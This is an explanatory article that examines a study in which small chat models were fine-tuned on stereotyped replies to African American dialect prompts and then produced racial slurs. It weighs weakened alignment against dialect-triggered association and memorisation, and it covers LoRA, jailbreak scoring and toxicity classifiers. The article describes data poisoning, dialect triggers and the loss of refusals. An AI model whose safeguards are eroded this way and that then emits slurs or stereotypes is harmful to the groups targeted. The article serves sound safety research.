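# When fine-tuning on harmful data without slurs makes a model produce them: weakened alignment or memorisation?

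## Safety training, fine-tuning and poisoned data

A chat model is a large language model, a program that generates text, trained by its developers to answer questions helpfully and decline harmful requests. Anyone with the right access can train the model further on a small dataset, which can weaken the restraint its developers built in. Sometimes the model then produces kinds of harmful text that the dataset did not contain. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) trained small chat models on racially stereotyped answers to prompts in African American dialect. The models then used racial slurs when answering hostile prompts, although the added examples reportedly contained none. The researchers concluded that the examples had weakened the models' safety training. Other explanations are possible, and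 telling them apart requires some knowledge of what each stage of training does to a model and how researchers measure the result.

### Pretraining and safety alignment

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a vast body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as taking weeks or months, using billions or trillions of examples and producing a "base model".

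Much pretraining text comes from the web and includes abuse. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) analysed 3 million pages sampled from three web collections and labelled as toxic 4.1% of the pages from Common Crawl, which is unfiltered, 3.9% of those from FineWeb and 2.11% of those from C4. The makers of FineWeb and C4 had already filtered on hateful and sexual keywords. More than half of the toxic content in Common Crawl is sexual, so hate speech is less common than the 4.1% suggests, but even a fraction of a percent of a web-sized collection is a great deal of text. A model's web pretraining data therefore very likely contains the common slurs many times, and probably contains stereotypes more often still, since a stereotype need not include any word that a keyword filter could catch.

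A base model continues text with no particular tendency to be polite. Developers therefore add safety alignment, which trains the model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful content. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) name two common methods in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the well-rated kinds more probable. Both methods adjust the weights that pretraining produced, but neither deletes words, so a slur is improbable after alignment but still possible.

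The most visible product of safety alignment is refusal, where the model declines to do what the user asked, and a jailbreak gets around it. Bengio and colleagues define jailbreaking as wording a prompt to bypass the model's safeguards. Researchers have since extended the term to models that, after a change to their weights, comply with plain requests they used to refuse. The slurs that Abbas and colleagues reported fit this wider sense, and their paper calls the behaviour "emergent jailbreaking".

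### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A company might fine-tune a general chat model on its own support conversations, for example. Each training example consists of a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. Qi and colleagues write the procedure as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that solves

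$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

where θ stands for the weights of the aligned model and *m* for the number of examples. In words: change the weights so that the target answers become as probable as possible in reply to their prompts.

The formula has no term for how the model should treat other prompts, and none that protects refusals. It also doesn't directly encourage words that are absent from the target answers. If anything, it discourages them, slurs included, because probabilities must add up to one, and raising the probability of the target word at some point in a sentence lowers the combined probability of the alternatives there. So when a fine-tuned model starts to produce a word that its fine-tuning data never contained, the word has become more probable as a side effect. The model uses the same weights for every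 prompt, so a change made for one set of prompts also affects others in ways that nobody specified.

Many researchers, including Abbas and colleagues, fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced to avoid retraining all of a model's weights. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only pairs of small matrices added to each layer. The product of each pair is a correction the same size as the weight matrix it modifies. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA pair of rank 8 (one matrix 4,096 by 8, the other 8 by 4,096) has 65,536. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

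LoRA training leaves the original weights frozen, so they still contain whatever the model retained from pretraining, including slurs, and whatever safety alignment added. Removing the LoRA add-on restores the original model. Any change in behaviour after LoRA training must therefore come from the add-on, which either holds new content or alters how the model uses the old content.

### Poison and explicit harm

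Poison is a set of harmful examples mixed into ordinary training data. Abbas and colleagues distinguish several kinds, two of which recur in this literature. A trigger-based attack ties the harmful output to a feature of the prompt, such as a rare phrase or a writing style, and the model behaves normally when that feature is absent. Semantic poisoning has no trigger and skews the model's output on a whole subject.

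Poisoned data also varies in how visible the harm is. Explicit harm shows in the words themselves, as with slurs or threats, but plenty of harmful text contains no such words. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) describe implicit hate speech as speech that conveys discriminatory intent through stereotypes, sarcasm, irony or metaphor, without slurs or profanity. Bad medical advice is another example, since it harms anyone who follows it but uses ordinary vocabulary. Qi and colleagues sort fine-tuning data similarly, into explicitly harmful, implicitly harmful and benign sets.

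Saying that a dataset contains no slurs is a much narrower claim than saying it contains nothing harmful. A text search can show whether the dataset contains any slurs from a given list, but someone has to read the examples to judge whether they are harmful. A model trained on slur-free stereotypes has still trained on contempt for a group of people, so the content of the poisoned data could matter a good deal in explaining why the model produces slurs.

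### Failing to refuse, producing toxic words, volunteering harm

Reports that fine-tuning has made a model "unsafe" group together three outcomes that can occur separately. The model may fail to refuse a harmful request, produce toxic words regardless of the request, or produce harmful content when the user did not ask for any.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, show that failing to refuse is different from producing toxic words. They asked fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative. One model gave a weak remark about the economy, which counted as fulfilling the request but scored only 0.040 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, a model refused a request for abuse aimed at Asian students and scolded the user for xenophobia. That refusal scored 0.548, so judging by toxicity alone would make it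 the worse response.

Researchers have to ask a model innocent questions to find out whether it volunteers harmful content, because harmful requests cannot reveal this. A slur in answer to a prompt designed to draw out racism shows that the model did not refuse and that it used a toxic word, but not how it would answer a question about the weather.

### How researchers score the responses

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Some benchmarks instead report the share fulfilled. SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories and a small language model trained to label each response as a refusal or not. When the team fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model several times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.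 A difference of a few percentage points between two models trained once each may therefore be due to chance.

Cruder studies detect refusals by searching the response for stock phrases of apology. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared this method with human ratings of 1,361 responses and found that it overstated the success of jailbreaks by 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many responses did not refuse and did not help either; some were incoherent. Their own measure, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the response refused, and then how specific and how convincing it was, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling those two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

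$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Any refusal scores 0. A non-refusing response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, scores 0.5. Because the formula combines willingness with capability, a model that no longer refuses can still score low if it has also lost its competence. StrongREJECT came much closer to the human ratings, with an average bias of 0.012. It was still in use in late 2026, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces its rubric, including an instruction to err towards the higher number when in doubt. It suits requests for information better than requests for abuse, because it is unclear what would make a slur "convincing".

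Toxicity classifiers score only the words of the response, not the request. The dialect experiment used Detoxify, a free tool that the content-moderation company Unitary trained on online comments labelled by human annotators. Under the labelling scheme in Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* model card, annotators were to call a comment "toxic" if it was rude or unreasonable enough that a reader might well quit the conversation. This definition describes rudeness more than prejudice. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* illustrates the consequences with a harmless sentence. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70% for toxicity, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid".

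The word "stupid" accounted for almost the whole score, though the sentence insults nobody. A courteous paragraph suggesting that people from some group are happiest in undemanding jobs demeans the whole group, but it may well score low because it contains no such word. Abbas and colleagues reported this pattern in some fine-tuned models, which had low Detoxify scores while producing answers full of racial stereotypes. But when Unitary tested a blunt statement that women are less intelligent than men, with no slur or swear word in it, the classifier returned 91.41%. A stereotype therefore seems to score low more because it is polite and indirect than because it lacks a slur.

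Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has the same weakness. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, it missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in a collection of explicit comments and 75.4% in a collection of implicit ones. The implicit collection was partly machine-written, which may exaggerate the gap; in a human-written collection of implicit hate, the miss rate was 55%. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) notes that a classifier's score reflects its confidence that a text is toxic, not the severity of the toxicity, so a rise in a model's average score from 5% to 35% does not mean the model has become seven times as hateful. Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun the scores in older studies. Detoxify's scores will remain checkable because it is free to download.

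Researchers use LLM judges, language models that score another model's responses against written instructions, to catch what classifiers miss. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 against AI companies' usage policies, and Abbas and colleagues had GPT-4o rate racial bias from 1 to 5 and pick out stereotypes from a list of ten. A judge can take account of meaning if its instructions call for it. The toxicity rubric in *Jagged Judges* (2026) lists implicit stereotyping under "moderately toxic", the middle of its five levels. But the rating depends on the instructions, and a judge given a list of stereotypes may find them rather easily. Its ratings mean little until the same judge, with the same instructions, has also rated a control model fine-tuned on the same ordinary data without the poison (a clean fine-tune).

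### What did the fine-tuning change?

If a model produces a word that its fine-tuning data never contained, what did the fine-tuning change? The word itself most likely came from pretraining, so its origin is only part of the answer. What needs explaining is why the model held it back before the fine-tuning and produced it afterwards. There are four main candidates, and more than one of them could be true of the same model:

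- Verbatim memorisation: the model is reproducing strings from its training data, whether from pretraining or from a fine-tuning set that was less clean than its makers believed.
- Trigger-bound association: the model has learned a link between a feature of the prompt, such as a dialect, and a hostile kind of response.
- Refusal loss: the model has become less inclined to decline harmful requests on any topic, and a hostile prompt now gets the answer it asks for.
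- Harmful disposition: the model has learned a tendency to produce harmful content even when nobody asks for it, and slurs are one form that this takes.

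## The dialect experiment and what it concluded

Abbas and colleagues were testing whether a style of writing could trigger hostile replies, not studying refusals. The slurs were a side finding, which they describe in two paragraphs without figures. Their main results help interpret that finding because they show how much the poisoning changed the models and how much the change depended on dialect.

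### Dialect prejudice without any poison

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a dialect with its own grammatical rules, such as an unchanging "be" for habitual actions. Language models treated people who write in it worse than others before anyone tried poisoning the models. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They put texts in AAVE and in standard American English into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says [text] tends to be", and compared how probable each adjective was as the next word. One part of the test used 2,019 AAVE tweets and translations of the same tweets, so that only the dialect differed.

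The 12 models tested ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the older models, the five adjectives with the strongest link to AAVE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the five that Americans most often chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted speakers of AAVE 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time.

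Training on human feedback made only the overt stereotypes more favourable. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did, and rated the adjectives each model favoured from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt only quoted AAVE, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be chance. They attribute this to developers knowing about overt racism and training against it, while the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

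Newer models show the same prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT model rate the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they rated the AAVE versions less favourably on nearly every trait, usually by a small to moderate margin. The gap widened when they saw both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about half. Labelling the dialects in the side-by-side test widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. This contrasts with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models were more favourable when the prompt mentioned race openly, and it suggests that safety training may not reliably suppress even open prejudice.

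There is also evidence that safety training hides such associations without removing them. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to complete sentences by filling in the name of a group. On race, the models declined to complete 13.6% of the sentences with a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one. When they did answer, they nearly always picked the group that fit the stereotype. The tests did not include AAVE.

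So the models very probably already linked the dialect to the stereotypes that Abbas and colleagues put in their poisoned examples. Fine-tuning may only have needed to strengthen that link. If so, a small number of poisoned examples could have a larger effect than they would with an arbitrary trigger, such as a nonsense word.

### How the experiment worked

Each poisoned example paired a synthetic prompt in AAVE with a stereotyped reply. The replies covered ten stereotypes of Black Americans, including criminality, laziness and absent fathers. The largest poisoned sets had 200 examples, 20 for each stereotype.

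Abbas and colleagues mixed these examples into Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the software company Databricks. Their smaller datasets had about 4,000 examples, of which 4, 40 or 200 were poisoned (0.1%, 1% or 5%). The larger ones had all of Dolly plus 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples (0.33%, 0.66% or 1.31%). They then used LoRA to fine-tune two of Meta's Llama-3.2 chat models, with one billion (1B) and three billion (3B) weights. An appendix covers two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B.

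For the main test, they gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and standard English and scored the replies with Detoxify. GPT-4o judged only the replies to the AAVE prompts.

The paper dates from July 2025. Its abstract, revised in October 2025, adds a Southern dialect to the poisoned styles but gives no figures for it, and the tables for all four models cover only AAVE and standard English. Hofmann and colleagues compared AAVE with Appalachian English and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain their AAVE results. Results for a second dialect would be useful because, if poisoning works as well in a dialect that attracts less racial prejudice to begin with, it doesn't depend on existing prejudice.

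### Toxicity rose, but unevenly

The table gives toxicity scores for models with no poisoned data and for models trained on the two datasets that contained 200 poisoned examples. In each cell, the first number is for AAVE prompts and the second is for standard English. The figures are presumably average Detoxify scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | No poison | 200 poisoned in about 4,000 | 200 poisoned in about 15,000 |
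|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.60 / 0.30 | 23.84 / 11.5 | 66.1 / 7.40 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5.30 / 0.80 | 35.07 / 4.47 | 2.43 / 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.95 / 0.74 | 2.46 / 2.10 | 24.1 / 1.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 / 0.37 | 14.53 / 4.85 | 19.95 / 0.55 |

At 5% poison, the 1B Llama's score on AAVE prompts rose from 0.60 to 23.84. Its score on standard English also rose, from 0.30 to 11.5, although every poisoned prompt was in AAVE. Both scores increased by a factor of about 40, though the ratios are unreliable with such small starting values. In their results, Abbas and colleagues write that standard-English inputs "remain largely unaffected", which is hard to reconcile with these scores. The October abstract's description of standard English as "comparatively lower yet not immune" is closer to the data. If the model had learned a trigger specific to AAVE, standard-English prompts should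 have scored about as low as before, so at least part of the change was more general.

The results in the last two columns are stranger. With the larger dataset, the AAVE score nearly tripled in the 1B Llama and rose about tenfold in Qwen, even though the same number of poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the data and their effect might have been diluted. In the 3B Llama, the score fell from 35.07 to 2.43.

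Abbas and colleagues suggest that model size, context length and the way triggers generalise may interact. Chance is a simpler possible explanation. Four of the six poisoned versions of the 3B Llama scored lower on AAVE prompts than the unpoisoned version, and among the larger datasets, the highest score (16.58) came from the one with the least poison (50 examples). Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move a small model's safety results by several percentage points, and Abbas and colleagues do not report repeating any training runs.

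The general finding that the poison made replies to AAVE prompts more toxic probably holds for the 1B Llama and for Mistral, whose scores rose with every increase in poison within each group of datasets. The claim that larger models are more vulnerable looks much weaker. At 5% poison, Mistral, the largest of the four models, scored below both Llamas, and in the larger dataset the 3B Llama's score hardly changed while the 1B Llama's was the highest in the study.

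Detoxify may account for some of the gap between the dialects. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 AAVE tweets and 10,000 standard-English tweets through toxic-bert, another classifier from Unitary. The AAVE tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.279, and the standard-English tweets 0.148. The two sets did not match in meaning, so part of that difference may come from what people were saying, and Ghimire did not test the newer Detoxify library. Still, if the poisoned models picked up AAVE from their training prompts and began to answer in it, the dialect alone could have raised their scores. A factor of about two is far too small to explain a jump from 0.60 to 66.1, but it is about the size of the gap between the dialects in the 1B Llama at 5% poison.

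### Stereotypes in the replies

Of the two Llamas, GPT-4o rated the 3B model at 5% poison highest. It found stereotypes in 72% of that model's replies to AAVE prompts and rated them 3.6 out of 5 for bias on average.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that very little poison is enough, but the evidence for this is thin. With four poisoned examples among 4,000, GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34% of Qwen's replies and 36% of Mistral's, and with 200 it found them in 42% and 36%. Fifty times as much poison made little difference, which suggests that GPT-4o would have found stereotypes in about a third of the replies anyway, either because the models produce them without any poison or because a judge given a list of ten stereotypes tends to find one. The tables for these two models have no zero-poison result to check this against.

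The samples were probably small as well. All 12 percentages for Qwen and Mistral are even numbers, as they would be if GPT-4o had scored 50 replies per model. With 50 replies, the measured rate for a model whose true rate is 40% could easily be ten points or more too high or too low by chance, and that range covers almost all the variation in the two tables.

### From slurs to weakened alignment

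Abbas and colleagues then tried hostile prompts, aimed at drawing out harmful or racist text. They report that the clean Llama models refused all of them and that the poisoned models answered with highly offensive content, including racial slurs. This is their "emergent jailbreaking", and in the October abstract they write that it suggests "weakened alignment rather than memorization". Their argument has five steps:

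1. The clean models refused the hostile prompts.
2. The poisoned models answered them, sometimes with slurs.
3. The poisoned examples contained no slurs.
4. So the models did not learn the slurs from the poison.
5. So the poison weakened the safeguards that had kept slurs from pretraining out of the models' answers.

Step 4 follows from step 3, because a model can't copy a word from examples that don't contain it. This is a useful result, but it only rules out memorisation of the harmful fine-tuning data. The model could still have memorised the slurs from pretraining text.

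Step 5 follows only if weakened safeguards are the sole alternative to copying from the poisoned data, and they are not. A model that had learned to answer AAVE with contempt might well produce slurs when hostile prompts were in AAVE, even if its refusals were otherwise intact. A model that had learned from demeaning replies to demean Black people in general might produce slurs in response to prompts in any dialect.

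Abbas and colleagues offer two explanations, that the poison weakens "internal safety thresholds" and that dialect serves as "an implicit jailbreak trigger". These lead to different predictions, but the paper doesn't report the comparisons needed to test them. If the thresholds are lower in general, a poisoned model should also comply with hostile prompts in standard English and with dangerous requests that have nothing to do with race. If dialect is the trigger, the model should comply mainly when the prompt is in AAVE.

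They note in their appendix that, during the jailbreak tests, prompts containing the word "Black" often met less resistance than prompts with more general or indirect wording. They suggest that the word may be a "soft trigger" in some of the poisoned models. If they are right, the subject of the prompt may have mattered as much as its dialect.

Step 3 also needs a closer look, because Abbas and colleagues describe the poisoned replies in two ways. The October abstract calls them "toxic or stereotyped", while the paper's conclusion calls them "without explicit toxic content". Both descriptions could be true of replies that are abusive but contain no slurs. But open abuse is much closer to slurs than polite stereotypes are, so it matters which description is right. They also write that the poison "did not directly inject harmful content", which is true only if harmful content means slurs.

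A smaller worry is that the label for one of the ten stereotypes, a stock character in films, contains a dated racial term, which Abbas and colleagues print with a letter masked. In the largest poisoned sets, 20 of the 200 examples illustrated that stereotype. A word search would show whether those examples contain the term.

### What the paper leaves out

Abbas and colleagues do not say how many hostile prompts they tried or how often these worked. Their phrase "often on the very first attempt" implies that some prompts took several attempts. If the team tried more times with the poisoned models than with the clean ones, that alone would produce some of the difference.

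It is also unclear which poisoned models produced slurs. Abbas and colleagues describe the behaviour as consistent across all the models they evaluated. If those include the four poisoned versions of the 3B Llama that were less toxic on AAVE prompts than the unpoisoned model, then slurs appeared even where poisoning had not raised toxicity in the main test. That would favour refusal loss over a general harmful disposition as the explanation. But the team may have tried the hostile prompts only on the most heavily poisoned versions, in which case the results would not support this inference.

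The word "clean" is also ambiguous. In their methods, Abbas and colleagues compare the fine-tuned models with "clean (pretrained) models", which sounds like Meta's originals. But the zero-poison row in their toxicity table lists 4,000 Dolly examples, which sounds like a model fine-tuned on Dolly without poison. This may be the most important gap in the paper. If the models that refused were Meta's originals, the poisoned models differed from them in having trained on thousands of Dolly examples as well as on the poison. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. For the datasets built on all of Dolly, the table has no row without poison.

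Finally, they do not say whether the hostile prompts were in AAVE or standard English. Dialect might affect refusals even in an unpoisoned model, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports a "dialect jailbreak" in which refusals almost disappear. Haq and Saldías asked two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings on race, religion, gender and politics. Some prompts stated the user's race, and others gave the instruction in a dialect.

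The headline result comes mainly from comparing the dialect prompts with the prompts that stated a race. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when the instruction was in AAVE, and 95 times when it was in plain standard English with no race given. So AAVE led to slightly more evasion than plain English. Most of the evasions were replies such as a request for the full prompt, not refusals on safety grounds, and the other model never refused. These results don't suggest that AAVE alone gets round safety training. A poisoned model might behave differently, but finding out would require testing it with the same hostile prompts in both dialects.

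### Dialect as a learned switch

A small experiment from December 2025, published on the forum LessWrong as *Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect*, comes closer to the question of dialect. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully in other areas too. The test questions were mostly innocent, such as how to make some quick money, and came in matching AAVE and standard-English versions. The author sampled ten answers to each version, and GPT-4o scored how well aligned they were.

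The original model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored nearly the same in standard English and AAVE. The author then tested a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, with all the training questions in standard English. On most of the test questions, this version gave better-aligned answers in AAVE than in standard English, though on a few the reverse was true. The bad behaviour seems to depend partly on whether a prompt resembles the training prompts in style, even though nobody had tried to build a trigger.

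For the last test, the author tried to train a model to be misaligned in AAVE but not in standard English. The training set had about 7,000 examples, half pairing AAVE questions with bad medical advice and half pairing standard-English questions with good answers. The resulting model scored lower for alignment in AAVE on every test question. However, some of its answers to three of the standard-English questions also fell below the threshold for misalignment.

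The experiment covers one model family and only a few questions, with AAVE versions written by a language model, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be elsewhere. But the design of its last test resembles that of Abbas and colleagues. In their data, too, AAVE prompts had demeaning replies and the ordinary prompts from Dolly had ordinary answers, so dialect reliably predicted the kind of reply. The results also look similar, with a strong effect in AAVE and some leakage into standard English. The main difference is that poison never made up more than 5% of Abbas and colleagues' data.

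A trigger-bound association is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the toxicity gap between the dialects. But it would not explain the slurs if the poisoned models produce them just as readily when the same hostile prompts are written in standard English.

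## What the model could have memorised

Abbas and colleagues treat evidence against memorisation as evidence for weakened alignment, and vice versa. Whether this is valid depends on what counts as memorisation. A model can memorise an exact string or an association between two things, and the absence of slurs from the harmful data is much stronger evidence against a memorised string than against a memorised association.

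### Two definitions

Verbatim memorisation concerns exact strings. A sequence is "extractable" if some prompt makes the model generate it with high probability. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) takes this definition from work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues and adapts it to fine-tuning. Under the adapted definition, the model has memorised a sequence if the fine-tuning data contains it and some prompt extracts it.

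The string also has to be long enough that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts the usual minimum at 50 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), or about 37 English words. A shorter match may be a common phrase, or the prompt may have supplied it. A single slur is far below that minimum, so its appearance in the output shows that the word is in the model's vocabulary but doesn't show that the model is reciting a particular text.

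Counterfactual memorisation asks what difference a training example made. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example *x* as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A(S)* is the model trained on *S*, and *M* measures how well that model predicts *x*. The score is the average performance on *x* of models that trained on it, minus the average performance of models that did not. If models that trained on a document predict 80% of its tokens correctly and models that did not predict 30%, the document scores 0.5.

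Zhang and colleagues estimated these averages by training 400 small models on each of three text collections, using a random quarter of the documents for each model. Unusual documents, such as a press release in capital letters (0.65), scored highest. Near-identical stock-market reports generated from a template scored about 0.04, because a model trained without one copy had still been trained on others.

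The two definitions therefore give different results for common text. A slogan that appears on thousands of web pages is easy to extract, but its counterfactual score is close to zero because deleting one page barely changes the model. Slurs are an extreme case, since no single pretraining document is responsible for a model's ability to produce them.

The same subtraction also works across examples. Zhang and colleagues define the *influence* of *x* on some other text *x′* by measuring performance on *x′* instead:

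$$\mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x')\big]$$

The dialect experiment is a rough version of this measurement, with the whole set of poisoned examples as *x* and an answer containing a slur as *x′*. Only the models trained with the poisoned examples gave such answers, so if the comparison was fair, the poison influenced the slurs even though it contained none. In the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained, strong influence usually occurred between texts that shared a lot of wording, but they suspected that more capable models would show it between texts that share only their meaning. Such influence is compatible with every explanation on the list, so it doesn't establish what the poison did to the model.

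### What the missing slurs rule out

The absence of slurs from the poison rules out only that the model copied them from the poison, which was unlikely anyway. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* found that fine-tuning data is very hard to extract from models fine-tuned with LoRA, even under relaxed criteria. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models memorise more of their fine-tuning data when fine-tuning updates the model's parameters, and the Llama models in the dialect study were small.

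The premise that the fine-tuning data contained no slurs is also fairly believable, because Abbas and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o write the poisoned examples, and a model with its own safety training would not readily include slurs.

The absence of a string from training data is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token sequences that the models could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Most of these had near-copies or shorter fragments left in the data, or followed a pattern the models could infer, such as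 counting. When they also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

A dataset can therefore contain no exact match for a slur and still teach the model to produce it. This is a minor concern for the dialect study, because someone can read all 200 examples and would notice a slur with a masked letter. A more serious possibility is that the model recalls the slur from pretraining.

### Recall from pretraining

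Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorised in earlier training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages in an author's style. In one condition, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, then prompted them with summaries of books by 32 other authors. The models reproduced passages of those books word for word, the longest over 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Since the fine-tuning data contained none of these books, the passages must have come from earlier training.

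The evidence is weaker for the paper's headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper points out that the figure counts any match of five words, that the summaries in the prompts may give away some of the wording, and that the models had 100 attempts at each excerpt. The paper's own breakdown supports the objection to short matches. In the tests across authors, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. But Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine, and agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text from earlier training. Those passages cover much of some books. GPT-4o, for example, produced 68.9% of *Coraline* in stretches of at least 50 words.

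The most relevant result concerns Llama-3.1-405B, because Meta released both the base model and the chat version. The base model reproduced a lot of book text and the chat version almost none, but fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami restored most of it. Cooper's objections apply to this comparison where it relies on short matches. The sequence is still the one that Abbas and colleagues propose for slurs, in which the model contains the material after pretraining, alignment suppresses it, and fine-tuning on different data makes the model produce it again.

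With the books, though, the output was memorised text. Weakened alignment explains why the text appeared, and memorisation explains where it came from. "Weakened alignment rather than memorization" is therefore a false choice unless "memorization" means only memorisation of the poison.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gives one reason to doubt that the poisoned models were reciting. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels made models reproduce long passages about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but machine-written stories released hardly any. The proposed explanation is that the fine-tuning data has to overlap with what the model saw in pretraining. The dialect poison was machine-written too, so it may be poor at bringing back long stretches of web abuse. But a model can use a slur without reciting the page it came from. Long matches between the abusive answers and web pages would be good evidence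 of recitation, but Abbas and colleagues quote none of the answers.

### Memorising first and generalising later

The model could have memorised from the poisoned data that AAVE prompts get contemptuous responses, then expressed that contempt with slurs it already knew. Its behaviour would then depend on memorisation even though the data contained no slurs.

A model that applies what it learned to new prompts in new words may still have begun by memorising it. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) show in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that memorising and generalising can be stages of one process. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. In the first stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B made 20 passes through the pairs, with a meaningless token between the two names in place of the relation. It then correctly answered 36% of ordinary-language questions about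 the pairs. In the second stage, the model made one pass through half of the pairs with a single ordinary wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on wordings it had never trained on rose to 76%, and the gain extended to pairs left out of the second stage.

Deeper memorisation helped the model generalise to new wordings. In the test on books and their authors, a model that had made three passes in the first stage reached 35% on new wordings after the second stage, while one that had made ten passes reached 98%. One would expect the opposite if rote learning and generalisation competed.

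Wu and colleagues also tried a harmful version of the experiment. After a model had memorised 100 statements of the form "A is the mother of B", they fine-tuned it on 50 statements that recast the relation as abuse. The model applied the abusive relation to the other 50 pairs too, but still answered questions about who was whose mother.

Something similar could have happened in the dialect study, with pretraining as the first stage and the poison as the second. Pretraining text contains slurs, stereotypes and contempt for Black people in the same places, and the poison could have taught the model to draw on that material when answering prompts in AAVE. This is only an analogy. Wu and colleagues worked with facts that have one right answer, and the first-stage data had paired each answer with the name in the question, whereas a hostile reply has no fixed pairing of this kind.

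The models had probably learned the stereotypes before the poisoning, but not necessarily the hostility. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examined three unpoisoned models, including Llama-3-8B, and found that their output expressed stereotypes of African Americans "in an extremely positive manner". If the Llama models in the dialect study were similar, the poisoning added the hostility.

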